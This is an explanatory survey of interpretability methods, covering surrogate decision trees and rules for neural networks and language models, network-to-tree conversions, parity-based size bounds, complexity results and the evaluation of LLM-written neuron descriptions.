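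A second case was an attack detector with 4,480 input features. The top tests in its tree used a counter in each packet whose value depends on the sender's operating system and its distance from the receiver. In the training data the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside, so the counter's value indicated which traffic was an attack.

Researchers have since made the causal check part of the definition of a good surrogate. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) looks for simple rules to stand in for transformers trained on tabular data. A rule must match the model's probabilities, accuracy and individual answers. It must also keep matching after an intervention that preserves only the components named in the rule.

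Surrogate trees are still used. In *HiBRIDGE*, Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) fitted them to networks that decide what a robot should say in a group conversation and whom it should address. For one version, they grew a separate tree for each decision in the sequence, such as whether to start a topic or respond to one. The language model GPT-5.4 then turned the path through each tree into ordinary sentences. In an online study, 20 people compared these step-by-step explanations with ones from a single tree for the whole decision. They preferred the step-by-step explanations in 45 of 80 comparisons and the single-tree ones in 23. Both the tree and the paraphrase can move the explanation away from what the network does, since the tree only approximates the network and the language model rewords the tree.

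Language models can also write the surrogate. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model wrote formulas that imitated 32 medical risk models, using only queries to the models and usually taking about 15 minutes. Its formulas were more faithful than an analyst's for 28 of the 32 models. They were least faithful for the neural networks, with a mean R² of 0.941, although the researchers had expected tree-based models to be the hardest to describe.

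All these networks are small by current standards; a language model has dozens of layers. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) found that the fidelity of ordinary trees levelled off or fell once a network had more than two or three layers, even when the tree only had to imitate the network near a single input.

### Rules for a language model's next token

The input to a language model is a sequence of words rather than a fixed list of features, so researchers usually replace the tree with rules or short programs that operate on text. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tried the simplest kind. An N-gram is a run of N tokens, and an N-gram rule predicts the next token by looking up what followed similar runs in the training text. For each of the last few tokens, a rule either keeps it, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches anything.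 After "the tired dog", one possible rule looks up every place in the training text where "the" is followed by any token and then "dog":

P(next token is t) = (number of times the pattern is followed by t) / (number of times the pattern is followed by anything)

Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. He then compared its predictions with those of several hundred such rules, which used up to seven tokens. On about 22,000 tokens from new stories, the best rule's top prediction matched the transformer's 78% of the time. For a transformer trained on Wikipedia, the two matched 68% of the time.

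Nguyen chose the "best rule" separately for each token, after seeing the transformer's output, by picking the rule whose probabilities were closest to that output. A surrogate has to predict without seeing the output. The closest thing to a real surrogate in the paper is a single fixed procedure that finds the longest run of up to seven preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in the training text and predicts from that run. It agreed with the transformer 56.7% of the time.

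When Nguyen allowed only unbroken runs of preceding tokens, as the fixed procedure does, but still chose among the rules after seeing the output, agreement was 65.6%. Choosing in hindsight therefore accounts for about nine points of the difference by itself. The other twelve came from adding rules with gaps and wildcards, which also meant there were more rules to choose from in hindsight. Nguyen makes a similar distinction and calls the rules descriptions of the predictions, not explanations, because they don't specify in advance which rule will apply.

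Early in training, the transformer's predictions moved closer to all the rules, including those that use only a few tokens. Later, they moved away from these short rules but kept getting closer to rules that use six or seven tokens. Predictions were closer to some rule when five transformers trained on the same stories in different orders agreed with each other.

### Programs in place of attention

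More recent work aims at parts of the model instead of its final output, and writes programs instead of looking up word counts. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, worked on attention heads. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head computes its own set of weights over the preceding tokens. The researchers showed a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, examples of one head's weights on a few sentences and asked for a Python function that would produce the same weights from the text alone. They measured the match by overlap:

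overlap = (sum of the smaller of the two weights for each pair of tokens) / (sum of the larger)

For about $150, the researchers obtained 1,664 programs, one for every head in four models. They then matched each head with the program in the collection that fitted it best. For more than 95% of heads in the two models they checked, that program had been written for another head. The mean overlap was 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion. An appendix gives lower means for GPT-2 small (61%) and TinyLlama (67%).

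Because the programs can be run, Hayes and colleagues could put them into the model in place of its heads, starting with the best matches. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16% on average. Scores on multiple-choice questions held up until 30 to 40% of the heads had been replaced.

This is a causal test and stricter than most tests of surrogates, but a comparison with deleting the same heads weakens the evidence. In TinyLlama, deletion raised perplexity no more than the programs did until about a quarter of the heads were gone. On the multiple-choice questions, programs and deletion gave nearly the same results until about half the heads were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Many of the best-matched heads put most of their attention weight on the first token of the text and contribute little. A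 program may imitate such a head accurately, but the model's performance can't confirm it. The heads that Hayes and colleagues replaced later provide better evidence, because the programs did less damage there than deletion. Even then, the programs supplied only the attention weights, while the original network still supplied the MLP layers and the information that attention carries from token to token.

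Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, replaced whole models, though very small ones, with programs in RASP, a family of programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. They trained transformers with one to four layers on tasks such as sorting a list or finding the most frequent letter in a string. They first translated each network into a program that does exactly the same thing, apart from an approximation in how the network rescales its vectors. This program is far too long to read, and for one four-layer model it had 16,201,616 lines. They then removed every line that hardly affected the output and replaced tables of weights with simple operations where possible. This shortened the four-layer model's program to three lines, which count how often each letter occurs and output the one with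 the highest count.

Huang and colleagues counted a program as successful if its answer matched the network's, token for token, on at least 90% of inputs. Success depended on whether the network could handle longer inputs than those it had trained on. They obtained a short program for all eight algorithmic tasks where some network could do this. They also succeeded with 9 of the 14 artificial languages, such as strings of correctly nested brackets, where the network could handle longer inputs. They failed on all three tasks and all three languages where it couldn't.

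This suggests that how hard a network is to imitate depends on what it has learned as well as on its size. A network that has found a general method can be summarised by stating that method, but one that relies on many special cases may have no short summary. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program because its training text is so varied, though it might contain readable programs for particular tasks.

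### Agreement on familiar inputs, divergence on new ones

Nearly all the figures so far come from test inputs that resemble those used to build the surrogate. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, examined what happens when the test inputs differ. Their first network was a two-layer transformer that had learned to close nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten levels deep. They simplified its second attention layer using common interpretability methods, such as compressing the vectors that determine the attention weights to a few numbers.

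On sequences with familiar patterns of nesting, the simplified model gave nearly the same answers as the original, even with only four numbers left per vector. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. With nesting deeper than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplified version with eight numbers per vector failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have concluded that the network generalises worse than it does.

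A simplification can also make the network look more reliable than it is. One version, in which the layer attended only to the bracket with the highest weight, matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The largest gap was on words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one attention head lowered agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. That head seems to copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same text. The gaps probably arise because compression keeps whatever varies most across familiar inputs, and a detail that varies little there may be important in a new situation.

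These simplifications keep far more of the original network than a decision tree does, so it would be surprising if trees did better. TREPAN's fidelity figures come from held-out examples in the same datasets, and the VPN tree went wrong when somebody altered the recordings. An auditor who needs to know what a model will do in unusual conditions should measure fidelity in those conditions, even if this means constructing them.

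### Should one use a transparent model from the start?

A surrogate is a second model that people can read, but the original network still makes the decisions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black boxes and use models that are interpretable to begin with, such as small trees. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the main reason for this position is that explanations made after the fact are unreliable and can mislead the people who depend on them. If a surrogate tree agreed with the network on every input, it could replace the network. Otherwise, it gives a false account of some decisions, and the person affected by a decision usually can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

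The usual objection to transparent models is that they are less accurate, and the Letter results support it much more strongly than the heart disease results. On heart disease, the C4.5 tree was 13.5 points behind the network, but the TREPAN tree was only 2.7 points behind. Most of the gap was therefore due to how C4.5 learned its tree, since a much better tree of readable size existed. This supports Rudin's argument, although Craven and Shavlik needed the network to find the better tree. On the Letter data, Frosst and Hinton closed only about a sixth of the gap, and their best tree was still 15 points behind the network. A hospital might reasonably give up 2.7 points of accuracy for a model its doctors can check, but few people would accept a loss of 15.

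Jacobs and colleagues reply that in their field, data from computer networks is too complicated for people to design good transparent models by hand. They would rather train a black box and use trees to find out what is wrong with it. Their VPN example partly undermines this argument, because a tree with three tests did exactly as well as the neural network on the test data, and the neural network's accuracy came from a flaw in the recordings. A researcher who had started with a small tree would have seen the flaw immediately.

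For language there is hardly a choice, because no transparent model comes close to a neural network. The fixed N-gram procedure is transparent in Rudin's sense, but it failed to reproduce more than two fifths of a small transformer's choices on children's stories. Nguyen gives the example of a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics, which looking up short runs of words could not satisfy.

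## Why do decision trees struggle to reproduce complex networks?

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) showed that a network of ReLU neurons always gives exactly the same outputs as some decision tree. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2023) later gave a formal proof for networks that pass their activations forward layer by layer. Such a tree has 100% fidelity on every possible input, not only on a test sample. But it is usually enormous, and its tests are nothing like "is x₁ above 0.5?".

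### From neurons to branches

A ReLU neuron is on when its weighted sum is above zero and off otherwise. Once we know which neurons are on, only plain weighted sums remain, so the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum of the inputs.

The conversion therefore turns each neuron into a test of whether its weighted sum is above zero, with one branch for yes and one for no. The test for a second-layer neuron differs from branch to branch, because which first-layer neurons are on determines how its sum depends on the original inputs. Each leaf stands for one combination of on and off neurons and holds the linear formula that the network applies to every input with that combination.

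For the XOR network, the two tests are "is x₁ + x₂ above 0?" and "is x₁ + x₂ above 1?":

| h₁ | h₂ | Inputs that reach the leaf | Formula in the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | sum of 0 or less | 0 |
| on | off | sum above 0 and up to 1 | x₁ + x₂ |
| on | on | sum above 1 | 2 − x₁ − x₂ |
| off | on | none | – |

A sum above 1 is also above 0, so no input reaches the last leaf and three leaves are enough. This tree is also right for values between 0 and 1, unlike the tree that tests x₁ and then x₂.

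Aytekin's own example is a network with four hidden neurons, trained on 5,000 points of the curve y = x² with x between −2.5 and 2.5. Its neurons use a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by 0.3 instead of replacing them with zero, so they still have two states each. Four neurons give 2⁴ = 16 leaves, but many of the tests are redundant. For example, a branch for values below −1.16 doesn't need to test whether x is below 0.32. After Aytekin removed such tests, five leaves remained:

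| Range of x | Network's output |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

This explains the network very well. As Aytekin points out, it shows that the network did not learn the symmetry of the curve, since the ranges are not symmetrical around zero. It also lets us predict what the network does far outside its training data. For x = 10, the output is about 32, although the square is 100.

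A decision tree that reproduces a neural network quickly becomes impractically large. A layer of 64 neurons has 2⁶⁴ combinations of on and off states, so the tree needs about 18 billion billion branches to cover them all. The number of branches that can be reached depends on how many inputs the layer has. With two inputs, each neuron's test draws a straight line across a plane, and 64 lines cut a plane into at most 2,081 pieces. With 64 or more inputs, all 2⁶⁴ combinations can occur. An MLP layer of the original transformer has 512 inputs and 2,048 neurons, so the maximum number of reachable branches, counted in the same way, has about 500 digits.

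The tests are also hard to read. Aytekin's tree is clear partly because the network has only one input, so every test compares x with a number. In a network with 512 inputs, every test involves a sum of 512 products.

Many language models use a smooth function instead of ReLU. Aytekin treats a smooth curve as infinitely many straight pieces, which gives the tree infinitely many branches at the first neuron. Approximating the curve with a few straight pieces makes the tree finite, but it no longer matches the network exactly and is still huge. With ten pieces per neuron, 64 neurons give 10⁶⁴ combinations. Attention is another obstacle because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Villani and McBurney show that when a network multiplies the outputs of two layers, the resulting formulas contain products of inputs and are no longer linear.

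### Building only the branches that data reach

In practice, inputs never reach most of these branches. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, RENTT, that keeps the tree small by running a dataset through the network, recording which combinations of states occur, and building branches only for those.

They compared RENTT with ECDT, an exact conversion algorithm from 2020, on three small classification datasets. According to the curves they fitted to their measurements, doubling the number of hidden neurons multiplies RENTT's running time by about 2.5 to 2.8 and ECDT's by about half a million. RENTT's memory use grows somewhat faster than its running time, by a factor of 3.2 to 3.7 per doubling. Extended to 10,000 hidden neurons, the curves predict that RENTT would take 3 to 30 minutes and need 31 to 630 GB of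 memory, while their workstation had 96 GB. Five MLP layers of the original transformer contain about 10,000 neurons. However, the program so far handles only fully connected networks, which have no attention.

Because of this saving, RENTT's tree is guaranteed to match the network only on the data that Monke and colleagues used to build it. A new input may produce a combination of states that never occurred in those data, and then the tree has no branch for it. The program can add the missing branch only by going back to the original network. Monke and colleagues mention a stricter version that would remove only the impossible branches and so be exact everywhere, but it would need much more time and memory. In a large network, nearly every example might have its own combination of states, and the tree would then be little more than a list of examples with a formula for each.

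Monke and colleagues also used the formulas in the leaves to check two popular feature attribution methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs around one input, and SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide an output among the inputs. They trained small networks on functions whose correct importances are known, such as the absolute value |x|. RENTT recovered the correct slopes, −1 for negative x and 1 for positive x. LIME's scores depended on its settings and stayed flat over ranges where they should have changed with x.

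SHAP also missed the expected values, mainly because it measures from a different baseline. For x = 0.8, RENTT gives x a score of 0.8, measured from zero, while SHAP gives it about 0.3, measured from the average output of 0.5. Both methods' scores add up to the correct output once the baseline is included, so the difference is not an error.

On real datasets the gaps were far larger. The scores from LIME, SHAP and a related method differed from RENTT's by at least 150% on average, and in one classification task by more than 10,000%. Monke and colleagues deliberately did not remove the difference in starting points from these figures, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to errors in the other methods' scores.

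### Odd and even

The conversion produces large trees, and for some networks no method can find a small one if each test looks at a single input. The clearest case is parity, which extends XOR to any number of inputs. It takes n bits and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1.

A network handles this easily because the answer depends only on the sum of the bits, s = x₁ + … + xₙ. *Lower bounds over Boolean inputs for deep neural networks with ReLU gates* (2017) describes parity as a zigzag line that is 0 at s = 0, 1 at s = 1, 0 at s = 2 and so on. Each bend in the line takes one ReLU neuron:

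f = relu(s) − 2·relu(s − 1) + 2·relu(s − 2) − … ± 2·relu(s − n + 1)

With n = 2 this is the XOR network. The formula uses n hidden neurons, and *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) also gives a proof for that number.

Now take a tree that tests one bit at each node. Suppose some path reaches a leaf without testing bit 7. Switching bit 7 changes the correct answer, but the input still reaches the same leaf, so the leaf must be wrong in one of the two cases. Every path therefore has to test all n bits, and the tree needs 2ⁿ leaves. For n = 20, that is 1,048,576 leaves, compared with 20 neurons.

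Accepting a few errors hardly helps. Assume that all combinations of bits are equally likely. A leaf that leaves any bit untested is right for exactly half of its inputs, and a leaf at full depth is right for the single input that reaches it. If the tree has a leaves at full depth, then

fidelity = ½ + a / (2 · 2ⁿ)

To reach 99% with n = 20, a must be at least 0.98 × 1,048,576, so the tree needs at least 1,027,605 leaves. A tree with 1,000 leaves has a fidelity of at most 50.05%, which is practically no better than random guessing. *The Role of Depth, Width, and Tree Size in Expressiveness* (2024) proves a general bound of this kind, showing that the error on parity stays substantial unless the number of leaves grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

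But this result depends on which tests the tree can use. If a test can compare the sum with a number, the tree needs one leaf for each possible sum from 0 to 20 and reaches the right one in at most five tests. *Fourier Growth of Parity Decision Trees* (2021) studies trees whose tests compute the parity of a set of bits, and such a tree solves the whole problem with a single test.

| What a test may ask (n = 20) | Leaves needed |
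|---|---|
| Is this bit on? | 1,048,576 |
| Are more than k of the bits on? | 21 |
| Is an odd number of the bits in this set on? | 2 |

The size of a tree depends on which tests it can use, so the same function can need a large tree with one set of tests and a small tree with another. The "m of n" tests in TREPAN belong to the second row, which is probably one reason its trees stayed so small.

Parity is an extreme case, and real networks may seldom compute anything like it. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) reports that small networks can express parity, but the right weights are hard to find by training. The size of the tree also depends on which inputs occur. If at most one bit is ever on, parity means "some bit is on", and a tree that tests the bits one after another needs only 21 leaves.

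A milder form of the problem is common, though, because neurons add up their inputs. One perceptron can compute whether at least 11 of 20 bits are on. A tree that tests single bits needs 352,716 leaves to get this right every time. A much smaller tree would still be right fairly often because, unlike with parity, a few bits give some indication of the answer.

### What could the tests be for text?

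The most obvious tests for a language model check single tokens, such as whether the fifth token is "not". These tests work poorly because adding one word at the start of the prompt shifts every later token, so the tree needs another branch to handle the same words in their new positions. Tests for whether a word occurs anywhere in the text avoid this problem but ignore word order.

Counting can help with text, as it does with parity. In "It is not true that nobody came", the two negations cancel out, so a test that counts negations is more informative than one that looks for "not". Nguyen's wildcard patterns are another option, since each can match many strings.

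Tests could also be about meaning, such as whether the user asks for medical advice. Trees with such tests could be far smaller, but a person or another model has to answer them for each prompt. If a language model does this, part of the explanation is hidden inside a second network. Tests on the network's own learned features have the same problem, because those features are only as clear as the descriptions people can give of them.

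A tree with the single test "does the network answer yes?" would have two leaves and 100% fidelity, but it would explain nothing. A small tree is therefore only informative if a person can answer its tests without running the network. Hospital records have named columns that can supply such tests, but there is no agreed list of them for language.

### When a limited depth is enough

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, worked out in general how a tree's depth, the number of tests on its longest path, depends on the tests it may use. Their main example is a classifier that separates points inside a ball (a disk in two dimensions) from points outside it.

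If each test can only compare a point's horizontal position with a number, no tree can separate a point inside the disk from one directly above it that lies outside the disk. On some data, then, every such tree fails, whatever its size.

If the tests can use straight lines in any direction, a tree can surround the disk with a polygon. More sides bring the polygon closer to the circle, so there is always a tree that is accurate enough. But the number of sides needed depends on the data. If most points lie very close to the circle, the polygon needs many sides to separate them, and there is no limit to how close the points can be.

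However, if no data ever fall in a narrow ring around the disk, any polygon whose edge stays within the ring classifies every point correctly. Eight sides are enough if the ring is one tenth as wide as the disk's radius, and 23 are enough if it is one hundredth as wide.

Bressan and colleagues proved that there are only three possibilities for any yes/no classifier and any family of simple tests. The first is that, for some data, no tree matches the classifier well. The second is that a good tree always exists, but no limit on its depth holds for all data. The third is that one fixed depth is enough for all data and every level of accuracy, though the tree itself may vary. A family of tests is simple here if it has a finite VC dimension, as straight-line tests do, which roughly means that the tests cannot divide arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way. For other families, the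 depth in the third case grows at most with the logarithm of the accuracy required.

Bressan and colleagues show that if decision trees can match a classifier to any chosen accuracy on any data, with a depth that depends only on the accuracy, then a single depth works for all accuracy levels. Surprisingly, this rules out classifiers that need, say, ten tests for 90% accuracy, a hundred for 99%, and so on without limit.

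The proof starts from the assumption that, for every distribution of data, some tree of fixed depth d does slightly better than guessing. For any finite set of points, a majority vote among a fixed number r of such trees is then correct on every point. We can turn the vote into a single tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on, then giving each final leaf the majority answer. The combined tree has depth at most r × d.

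Ordinary surrogate trees usually face the middle possibility. In the XOR network, h₂ is on when x₁ + x₂ is above 1, so its boundary is a slanted line. A tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate this line with a staircase, while a single test on the sum would match it exactly. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a staircase of 25 equal steps is right 99% of the time. The more closely the inputs crowd around the line, the more and smaller steps the tree needs for the same accuracy, with no upper limit on their number.

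When tests may use weighted sums of all the inputs, every ReLU classifier falls under the third possibility, because the conversion gives a tree with one test per hidden neuron and one more for the final answer. Bressan and colleagues call such classifiers "uniformly interpretable", even though the fixed depth could be many thousands. Their theorem is about whether the depth has a limit, so it does not guarantee that anybody could read the tree.

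### Fewer examples in every branch

Even when a fairly small tree exists, a tree-growing program has to find it from data, and each test splits the data further. If a million examples are spread evenly across the leaves, a tree of depth 10 has about 977 per leaf, and a tree of depth 20 has less than one.

A decision tree divides its training examples among its branches, so it has to learn the same thing again in each branch where it matters. A tree that computes the parity of 20 bits, for example, needs 524,288 separate tests for the last bit, one for each combination of the 19 bits before it. A network doesn't divide its examples this way, so during training a neuron's weights can change in response to every example for which the neuron is on, whatever the other neurons do.

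TREPAN's made-up inputs reduce this problem, but they are harder to produce for text. Drawing each word separately produces nonsense, and the network may behave differently on nonsense than on real prompts. Extra labels also don't guarantee that the program building the tree will find good tests. With parity, splitting on any bit leaves equal numbers of yes and no answers in each branch until only one of the parity bits is left to test. Until then, a program that chooses one test at a time has no reason to prefer one bit over another, and could pick one that doesn't affect the network's output.

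The converted trees show where the training data has gaps. In another of Aytekin's examples, a small network separates two crescent-shaped groups of points, and its tree has some leaves that no training example reaches. The network still gives answers in those regions, but there were no training examples there to correct them. Monke and colleagues suggest using RENTT's counts of examples per branch to find such regions and collect more data for them.

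### Questions that are easy for trees and hard for networks

People accept these difficulties because questions about a tree's decisions are easier to answer. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) made this precise for models with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output. They called one type of model more interpretable than another if certain questions about its decisions are computationally easier to answer.

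| Question | Decision trees | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|
| How few inputs must change to change the answer? | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle the answer, whatever the others are? | fast | coNP-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest give a yes? | fast | #P-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles the answer? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

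"Fast" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The other entries are classes of problems. Under standard assumptions, no method solves every case of these problems fast, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

The question in the top row shows why trees have the advantage. Starting from the leaves, a program works out the fewest inputs that must change to get from each node to a leaf with the other answer. At each node it compares the two branches, adds one change for the branch that the input doesn't already take, and keeps the smaller total. After one pass through the tree, the number at the root is the answer. In a network, changing one input can affect every neuron, and there is no similar shortcut for the general case.

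Barceló and colleagues also found that deeper networks are computationally harder to interpret. If the weights are restricted in certain ways and an assumption about complexity classes holds, finding the smallest change to an input that alters the network's output is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6.

Despite these results, converting a network into a tree does not necessarily make the questions easy. The time needed to answer them depends on the tree's size, and a fast method is of little use on a tree with 2⁶⁴ branches. The results also apply only to trees that test one input at a time, whereas converted trees test weighted sums. A tree with a single such test is a perceptron, for which the counting question is already #P-complete.

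Some of the differences also depend on which question is asked. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) studies how hard it is to find the smallest set of input features that determines a model's output for every input, rather than for a single decision. For trees, this global version is fast to compute, while the local version is NP-complete. The global version is also easier for neural networks, but the local version is easier for linear models. Barceló and colleagues note that their measure concerns the worst case and does not measure what people understand.

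### Networks struggle with trees too

Neural networks also have difficulty reproducing decision trees, so trees are not simply the weaker kind of model. In *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, Kumar (2026) studied how a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons reproduces a tree. A tree that tests single inputs divides the space into boxes with sharp edges, and its output jumps from 0 to 1 at an edge. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so it has to slope between 0 and 1 instead.

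Kumar measures a network's complexity by a quantity that, with one input, is essentially the total change in the slope of the network's output. For the output to rise from 0 to 1 over a distance w, its slope has to go from 0 to 1/w and back to 0, a total change of 2/w. That total is 200 for a distance of 0.01 and infinite for a true jump. A network whose complexity has a fixed limit therefore can't match the tree's output to arbitrary accuracy, however many neurons it has.

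Rounding off the edges doesn't necessarily help. When the tests involve several inputs, the measure usually stays infinite even if a ramp or an S-shaped curve replaces each jump. Blurring the whole box makes the measure finite, but Kumar's upper limit for it then grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

The gap disappears if only the final yes or no matters. Kumar constructs a smooth function with finite complexity that equals 1 everywhere inside the box and less than 1 outside. Answering yes wherever the function reaches 1 recovers the box exactly. Whether a shallow network can imitate a tree thus depends on whether it must match the tree's numerical output or only the answer after a cutoff. The result does not cover networks with more layers. Still, as in the parity example, each model has difficulty with functions that are simple for the other, shallow networks with sharp boxes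 and trees with sums of many inputs.

### Is a large tree any easier to read than the network?

One objection to all these efforts is that a tree with a million leaves is no more readable than the network it came from. Monke and colleagues largely accept this about their own trees, which they describe as "too complex to understand" without further simplification.

Defenders of large trees usually argue that a reader can explain one decision by following a single path, without reading the whole tree. Even the parity tree with over a million leaves has paths of only 20 tests. If each test checks a single named input, the path is a list of conditions that guarantee the answer. But some of those conditions may be unnecessary, and finding the shortest sufficient list is one of the problems that can be hard even for trees.

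This defence fails for converted trees. Converting one MLP layer of the original transformer would put 2,048 tests on a path, each with 512 weights. These more than a million numbers are exactly those in the layer's first weight matrix. The tree adds only a record of which neurons were on, which was available without it.

Monke and colleagues deal with the problem by keeping only the formula in the leaf and turning it into importance scores for the inputs. These scores are correct only within that leaf. In the XOR network, raising x₁ raises the output at the input 0.4, 0.4 but lowers it by the same amount at 0.6, 0.6. A reader therefore also needs to know where the leaf ends, and that information was in the discarded tests.

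A large tree can be useful when a computer searches it, for example to find the smallest change that would reverse a loan decision. The tree then has to fit in memory, and each of its tests has to use a single input. It is hard to meet both requirements when the network adds up many inputs.

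## How are neurons described in words, and how well do the descriptions predict them?

A neuron description covers a single neuron, whereas a tree that reproduces an MLP layer exactly has to contain all of the layer's weights. Language models have hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, far too many for people to inspect one by one, so other language models write nearly all the descriptions and usually test them too.

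### Writing a description and scoring it

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set out the procedure that most later work follows. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran the model on 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each and recorded the activation of every neuron on every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, with the activation marked on each token. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to respond to.

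To test the description, they gave it to a "simulator", again GPT-4, along with ten excerpts but none of the activations. Five excerpts contained very high activations and five were random. The simulator predicted the activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the description's score was the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

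The XOR network's neurons are easy to describe: h₁ gives "how many inputs are on", and h₂ activates when "both inputs are on". On the four on/off inputs, each description has a score of 1 for its own neuron. But h₁ also shows how lenient the score is:

| Inputs | Activation of h₁ | "How many inputs are on" | "At least one input is on" | "Both inputs are on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
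| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The last two descriptions contradict each other whenever exactly one input is on, yet both score 0.82 for the same neuron. The description of h₂ is also slightly inaccurate when the inputs can take values between 0 and 1. With both inputs at 0.6, h₂ has an activation of 0.2, although neither input is fully on.

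In the post announcing the GPT-2 results, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and OpenAI called most of the well-described neurons "not very interesting". The method also worked worse on larger models, possibly because neurons in later layers are harder to describe. Scores improved when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them, but people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. In 2024, however, automatic descriptions of a sample of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for hand-written ones.

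A low score can mean that the description is bad, that the simulator misapplied it, or that no short description would fit the neuron. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns rather than the quality of the description. Many researchers now use a simpler test, called detection, in which a model reads the description and a passage and predicts only whether the neuron activates on that passage.

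### The same neuron on different texts

Describing a neuron from its top passages can mislead, because those passages depend on which texts are searched. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. In questions from Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. A description based on only one of these collections would have seemed convincing but been wrong about the others.

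This neuron was not unusual. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was a neuron's top ten or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets but in only 14% of the random ones. Across four collections of text, the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of all the neurons, and both annotators found patterns in 82% of the resulting sets of top sentences. A clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron is a special unit. The researchers think these patterns arise because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region of the vector space, which would explain why the pattern changes with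 the collection.

The "neurons" in this study are the 768 numbers in BERT's final vector for a sentence, not hidden units of an MLP layer, so the figures may not carry over to MLP neurons. The advice to look for a neuron's top passages in several kinds of text does carry over. For a language model, these should include at least ordinary web pages, conversations and code.

### New sentences and swapped activations

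In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the best GPT-2 descriptions, drawn at random from about 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence. The researchers then checked whether the neuron activated. They also collected sentences that activated the neuron and checked whether the description fitted them.

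The neurons activated on 64% of the cases that fitted their descriptions (precision), and the descriptions fitted 50% of the cases that activated the neurons (recall). For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and one described as "years, specifically four-digit years" activated on 1959 but not on 2003. Descriptions assigned to random neurons got nothing right, so the real descriptions contained some information. Descriptions with higher original scores did not do better on the new sentences, but all 300 had scored above 0.8, which left little room for a relationship to appear.

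Huang and colleagues explain how a poor description can get a nearly perfect score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about half of the years it mentions, but the original test reveals this only if one of the few excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, there is about a 0.5% chance that at least one of the five random excerpts will. Testing the neuron on sentences generated from the description reveals the mistake.

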